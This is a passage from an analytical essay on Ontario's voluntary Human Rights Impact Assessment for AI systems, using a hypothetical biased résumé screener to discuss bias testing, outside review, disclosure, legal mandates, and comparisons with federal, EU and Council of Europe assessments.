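The LCO and OHRC say that Canadian law recognizes no acceptable percentage of discrimination. Under the US "four-fifths rule", by contrast, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* describes demographic parity as a stronger version of this rule. The women's selection rate here is 60% of the men's. If it rose to 25%, it would be 83% of the men's rate and satisfy the US rule.

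Small numbers are another difficulty. With 80 qualified men and 45 qualified women, the standard error of the gap in their selection rates is about 9 percentage points, so the company could easily observe no gap when the real one is 10 points. It should report this uncertainty in the last part of question 31.

The final two questions are whether the organization has tried de-biasing techniques and whether it has tried red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. The company could submit pairs of résumés that are identical except for a two-year gap and see whether the scores change. If they do, it could remove the gap as a factor and test again. It could also set a lower passing score for women, but that would openly treat applicants differently by sex, and the company would probably need to show that it was running a special program. The assessment does not warn that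 some de-biasing methods carry legal risks.

### Whether outsiders should check

An organization completes the HRIA itself, and nobody has to review the result. Some people in the LCO's consultations feared this would lead to "ethics washing", in which a company advertises its ethics without really complying with the law. Others asked whether outside review was needed, since organizations remain legally responsible for their systems.

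Lindsay and Thomas agree with the critics. They accept self-evaluation for low-risk systems, but think high-risk ones need an external evaluation, or at least an external review of the completed HRIA. They are also wary of relying on the growing industry of private AI auditors, who may lack independence, and they want some form of government oversight. They were writing for the LCO alone, and the joint tool goes no further on this point than question 28.

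The LCO has the better argument. Legal responsibility works as a check only if somebody complains, and a woman the screener rejects would see only her own rejection, not the 30% and 18% figures. An outside reviewer could ask for those figures. A voluntary questionnaire cannot compel a review, but it could have recommended one outright for categories IV to VI.

The OHRC has since moved in the same direction. In their 2026 principles, the OHRC and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario write that institutions should be subject to review by an independent body with the power to order corrections. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which reports on a committee study from February to May 2026, includes "the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms" among its concerns.

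### Whether to publish the results

Most people the LCO consulted wanted some disclosure but disagreed about how much. Many private-sector participants asked whether organizations would complete the HRIA if they had to reveal the risks they found, including risks they had already dealt with. Some worried that a duty to disclose would create a "perverse incentive" not to do the assessment.

The worry is reasonable while the assessment is voluntary. If the warehouse company writes down that its software advances 30% of men and 18% of women, it creates a document that a rejected applicant could use against it. A competitor that never tests its software has no such document, although it is just as liable for any discrimination. If the assessment were compulsory, companies couldn't skip it, but they could still be tempted to test less thoroughly or write vaguely.

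Lindsay and Thomas want public bodies to be legally required to post at least a summary in a public AI registry, because governments have sometimes failed to disclose systems even after promising to. They suggest more tentatively that disclosure by private companies could depend on the level of risk. A summary seems a sensible compromise for both, as long as it includes the test results, because an applicant would learn nothing from a statement that the company "assessed and mitigated" bias.

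### Whether to award a pass, and what completing the form is worth

Many businesses told the LCO that the HRIA would have much more influence if it led to a certificate or licence that they could advertise and rely on if someone challenged their system. Human rights experts and academics advised against this because discrimination cases depend heavily on their facts and AI systems are unpredictable. They also feared that a certificate would excuse organizations from liability when something later went wrong.

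The LCO agreed with the experts, though it acknowledged that a certificate would encourage more organizations to use the tool. It agreed partly because human rights enforcement in Ontario examines what has already happened to a person, whereas the HRIA is meant to find problems in advance. A certificate issued to the screener in January could not show how a retrained version treated an applicant in June. Lindsay and Thomas describe the six categories and the suggestions in Part B as a practical compromise. The categories could still become an informal grade if a vendor advertised its product as "category III".

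The LCO and OHRC state that neither complying with the HRIA nor relying on it protects an organization from liability or a finding of discrimination. Good intentions do not protect it either. *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook* (Dobson, 2026) makes this point to Canadian employers in light of the lawsuit against Workday, a human resources software company.

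The completed form may still be useful as evidence. In *Moore*, the school district's defence failed partly because it had not assessed the alternatives. A company would be better placed if it had recorded its alternatives, tested them and explained why each would cause undue hardship. But the form could hurt a company that recorded the gap between men and women and kept using the screener.

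## Legal force, comparison with other assessments, and use

No law requires an organization to complete the November 2024 HRIA, but an employer that skips it is still liable if its software discriminates. The LCO thinks the law should require some kind of human rights assessment, but not necessarily this one.

### Whether the law should require an assessment

Many of the people the LCO consulted said the HRIA had to be mandatory to work, because organizations would otherwise complete it carelessly or not at all. Others, who were thinking mostly of private companies, wanted organizations to be free to adopt and adapt it. They worried that detailed rules would deter innovation or not fit a particular business, and pointed out that guidelines are easier to update than statutes when technology changes quickly. Some businesses also feared that another assessment would duplicate or conflict with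 the ones they already did.

Lindsay and Thomas respond by proposing a statute that would require public and private organizations to assess the human rights effects of their AI systems, but leave the form of the assessment to standards, policies and directives. A hospital and a bank could then use different questionnaires to meet the same duty. The LCO wants both Ontario and the federal government to pass such a law, since neither can regulate every employer in the province. Its second choice is to put the duty in regulations.

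The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2024, required organizations using high-risk systems to assess them every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, the same intervals the HRIA recommends. The assessment had to cover the risk of discrimination, but the Act did not supply a form for it.

The faults in Part A are a good reason to keep the details out of legislation. If Ontario had written the November 2024 sorting rules into a statute, an employer following them literally would have had to classify the résumé screener as a lawful exception, and only the legislature could have corrected the mistake. Because the questionnaire is voluntary, the two commissions can correct it by publishing a new version.

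The LCO is probably too optimistic when it says that a legal duty would "strongly mitigate" ethics washing, since a company could still give vague answers. The duty would be more effective if it came with the outside review that the LCO also supports for high-risk systems.

The LCO's answer to the complaint about regulatory burden is also incomplete. The LCO says the HRIA creates no new obligations because organizations must already obey human rights law. That is true of the voluntary tool, and it shows why a company can't object to the underlying standard. But a statutory duty to assess would be a new obligation requiring staff time and legal advice, and legislators would have to decide whether the discrimination it prevented justified the expense. For systems that decide who gets a job or a home, it very likely would.

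### What Ontario and federal law require

Ontario's main statute on government AI is the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA). It would require certain public sector bodies to develop an "accountability framework" for their AI systems, and it provides for disclosure, reporting and prohibitions. Lindsay and Thomas note that the Act doesn't mention human rights. They think a public body could use the HRIA to meet some of the Act's requirements.

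The province brought EDSTA's cyber security provisions into force in January 2025 but held back the AI provisions, so a public body needs to check whether those have since taken effect. Even in force, the AI provisions would depend heavily on regulations that define which bodies and uses they cover. They would not apply to the warehouse company.

Ontario's ministries and provincial agencies must also follow the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which took effect on 1 December 2024. They must explain why they are using an AI system, identify and assess its risks, plan how to control them, and report on the results. The directive does not explicitly require an impact assessment, and a ministry could satisfy it with a general risk assessment with little on discrimination.

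Private employers have a narrower duty. Since January 2026, Ontario's Working for Workers Four Act has required employers with at least 25 employees to say in publicly advertised job postings if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. If the warehouse company is that large, it must tell applicants that software screens their résumés, but it doesn't have to disclose the gap between men and women.

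At the federal level, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have required developers of "high-impact" systems to identify and reduce possible bias and harm before deployment. It died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Even if it had passed, according to Lindsay and Thomas, it would not have applied to most government services or to areas such as accommodation and education, where discrimination is a continuing problem. *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*, published by the think tank Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, also notes that AIDA would have assessed only high-impact systems, and it accuses the federal government of rushing into an AI strategy while ignoring well-documented harms.

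That strategy, "AI for All", has revived demand for assessments. Canadian HR Reporter's *Human rights, labour advocates raise concerns about ‘AI for All’ strategy* describes a joint statement that singles out employment as a high-risk area and calls for human rights impact assessments before employers deploy AI. The HRIA already recommends this, but employers are free to disregard it.

In its 2026 study, the Senate of Canada's human rights committee lists algorithmic discrimination and growing workplace surveillance among its concerns. It warns that the harms of AI may outweigh the benefits unless people apply "a human rights lens" to developing and deploying it. This supports the LCO's general aim, though a compulsory assessment is only one way to pursue that aim.

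### The gap in criminal justice

EDSTA exempts AI used by courts and tribunals and in the criminal justice system, including policing. Lindsay and Thomas object strongly because the exemption could leave facial recognition and predictive policing "effectively unregulated" even though those systems are among the most dangerous. The police must still obey the Code and the Charter. But a person wrongly stopped because of a facial recognition match would have to discover the software's role and then bring a case. An accountability framework might have exposed the problem before anyone was stopped.

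Some local rules exist. The Toronto Police Services Board, which oversees the city's police, has had an AI policy since 2022. Lindsay and Thomas list it among Canadian examples where assessment appears to be mandatory, but a board's policy applies only to its own police service.

The LCO returned to the subject in *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), its final report on policing and the courts, published on 22 October. It heard from more than 1,400 people for the project, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). Jacqueline So's *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (2026) reports that the LCO wants a compulsory impact assessment specifically for criminal justice AI, along with continuous auditing and public disclosure. Under the proposal, Ontario would amend EDSTA or pass complementary legislation, which would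 also set mandatory risk categories.

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) has made 29 recommendations that together would address several weaknesses of a voluntary questionnaire. They include standardized risk assessments, a public registry of AI systems and a dedicated supervisory body. Police services would have to assess their systems in a set way and disclose that they use them, and someone outside the service would be responsible for checking. Until the supervisory body exists, the LCO would give extra oversight duties to existing institutions, such as the Inspector General of Policing. These are recommendations, and the LCO's report said in October 2026 that no Canadian government had yet enacted laws or regulations on the use of AI by police or criminal courts.

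### How the HRIA compares with three other assessments

Canada's federal government has its own Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which departments must complete under a Treasury Board directive on automated decision-making. Lindsay and Thomas cite the directive and assessment as an example of the model they want, in which one document imposes a binding duty and another contains the questions. The federal version is a weaker form of that model because the directive is an internal government policy, not a statute.

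Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems. Lindsay and Thomas say in one passage that this duty falls on developers, though they correctly name deployers in their endnote. The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

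HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment, comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. It accompanies the Council's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, which Canada has signed. The Convention requires its parties to have a framework for managing AI risks, but they do not have to use HUDERIA.

| | HRIA (November 2024) | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | EU assessment under Article 27 | HUDERIA |
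|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Mandatory under a government directive | Mandatory under EU law | Voluntary guidance |
| Who is covered | Any organization | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Mainly governments; others may use it |
| Rights covered | Freedom from discrimination | Individual rights, health, economic interests and the environment | All fundamental rights | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
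| Result | One of six categories | One of four impact levels | A written assessment with no score | A risk assessment and a plan to reduce harm |
| Publication | Optional | Results on the Open Government Portal | Results go to a regulator; public authorities also register a summary | Left to the user |

The row on coverage matters most for the résumé screener. The Toronto warehouse company is not a federal department, so the federal assessment doesn't apply to it. A private warehouse company in Germany would not have to complete an Article 27 assessment either, even though the AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. It would have other duties under the Act, and the software's vendor would have to examine the training data for bias, but the company would not have to write down how its use of the software might affect women's rights.

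Article 27 would cover a public hospital in Germany that bought the same software. The hospital would have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. But Article 27 doesn't require the hospital to compare selection rates, so it could identify "possible bias against women" as a risk without finding the 12-point gap. The HRIA is better on this point because question 15 calls for that comparison.

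The HRIA can miss errors that affect every group equally. For example, a government department might use software to stop benefit payments to people who no longer qualify, and the software might wrongly cut off 4% of recipients in every group. If there are 10,000 recipients, 400 people would lose money they are entitled to. The department would find no difference by race, sex or disability, so it could put the system in category III, "no differential treatment". Some of the measures in Part B might reveal the errors, but the category would not.

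The federal assessment is more likely to rate this system as serious, because its questions cover the effect on people's economic interests and how easily the department could reverse a mistake. The answers determine an impact level from I to IV, and the directive sets stricter requirements for higher levels. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A tired official might still approve whatever the software suggested, but would at least have a chance to notice that a recipient still qualified.

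The federal assessment has also had a gap. As of March 2025, according to Lindsay and Thomas, its directive did not cover fraud detection, biometric or behavioural assessment systems used outside administrative decision-making. A department might have argued that software that only picked claimants for investigation made no decision about them. Under the HRIA, the answer to question 5 is "yes" if a score may influence a decision. If the software picked 9% of immigrants and 3% of everyone else, the HRIA's comparison of results would show the disparity.

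HUDERIA's assessment of harm is the broadest. Its users consider how serious an effect is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. The HRIA's categories depend on "yes" and "no" answers, so a screener with 400 applicants can fall into the same category as one with four million. A government following HUDERIA should also notice if people who lost their benefits had no effective way to appeal, because that is a problem for the rule of law even when it affects everyone equally. Because HUDERIA is so broad, an Ontario employer cannot use it to determine whether a particular rule is justified under the Code.

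EU law requires its assessment only for high-risk systems, while the LCO wants at least some human rights analysis of every system. Lindsay and Thomas cite a warning from the Canadian Human Rights Commission that many "low-risk" systems could add up to systemic discrimination. For example, if a tool for targeting job advertisements, a résumé screener and an interview scheduler each let women through at 90% of the rate for men, women would get through all three at about 73% of the men's rate. The HRIA would cover each tool, but an employer that assessed them one at a time could dismiss every gap as small. To detect the combined effect, the employer would also need to compare the people at the start of the process with the people it hired.

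Lindsay and Thomas suggest incorporating all or part of the HRIA into Canada's federal assessment. A federal department that did this would get a legal analysis of discrimination and keep the federal questions about other harms.

### One tool for everyone

During the LCO's consultations, people made two complaints about the HRIA's breadth. Some said AI raises different problems in different fields, so a general questionnaire would be too vague for policing or banking. Others said the HRIA would be too much work for small organizations and would give an advantage to large competitors with compliance departments.

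The LCO and OHRC kept a single tool because they wanted a consistent starting point, and because every organization must obey human rights law whatever its size or sector. They encourage each sector to adapt it. Lindsay and Thomas give the example of an assessment for banks that the Australian Human Rights Commission developed with National Australia Bank and published in 2023. The bank assessment combines general human rights questions with specific ones about whether a system judges creditworthiness, sets the price of a banking product or gives customers automated advice.

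This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. For instance, an Ontario bank's version could add a question about postal codes in credit scoring, and a hospital's could cover software used to decide which patients to see first. But a national human rights commission and one of the country's largest banks backed the Australian version, and a landlord with twelve apartments would have to write one without that kind of support.

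In their list of limitations, Lindsay and Thomas write that no single assessment can adequately consider the human rights implications of every AI system, and they name credit scoring, hiring, benefits and policing as very different contexts. By October 2026 the LCO was recommending a dedicated assessment for criminal justice. A general tool can still be the foundation for specialized ones, but the LCO evidently doesn't think it is enough for policing.

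The complaint about small organizations is harder to answer. If the warehouse company spent an average of half an hour on each of the 59 questions in the two parts, the assessment would take about 30 hours, while reading all 400 résumés would take 20. A company that hires once a year would do better to read the résumés, but one that receives 400 applications every month would save far more time than it spent on the assessment, even if it repeated it every year.

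For a small employer, the burden of the assessment may be a useful sign that the software isn't worth buying. It is less useful if the employer has no practical alternative or the software is built into a product it needs. A shorter version for small organizations would help, as would vendors doing the technical testing once and sharing the results with all their customers. Each customer would still have to check how the software performs on its own applicants, because a screener that treats men and women equally at one company may not do so at another.

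### Announcements, use and the revision

Law Times' *Ontario Law Commission releases background on artificial intelligence human rights impact assessment* covered the Backgrounder, and its *Ontario Human Rights Commission 2024–25 annual report touches upon AI impact assessments* noted that the OHRC had mentioned the tool when announcing its annual report. These articles show that the two commissions promoted the HRIA, but not that anyone completed it.

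Lindsay and Thomas write that they are "confident" organizations can and will integrate the HRIA into their other assessments. They base this on consultations in which many large organizations described existing "responsible AI" frameworks and wanted a tool that would fit into them. These consultations are evidence of interest from organizations that already had compliance staff, but they provide little evidence about smaller ones. A company that asks for a compatible tool may also decide not to use it.

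Use of the HRIA would be hard to measure from outside, because a company that completes it can keep it private. A federal department has to publish the results of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, so a researcher can read them and look for departments that have not complied. Even a count of completed HRIAs would not show whether the tool reduces discrimination. Better evidence would be a company's selection rates before and after the assessment, with an account of what it changed. If the warehouse company stopped penalizing work gaps and the share of women it advanced rose from 18% to 27%, some of the increase could reasonably be credited to the HRIA, provided that the applicants and the job had stayed much the same.

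By spring 2026, the two commissions had announced a revision of the tool. The Law Commission of Ontario attributes the revision to stakeholder feedback and changes in the law on AI, so people have at least read the tool closely enough to comment on it. The Law Commission has not said which questions will change, so organizations using the November 2024 version cannot be sure that the new one will correct the errors in Part A.
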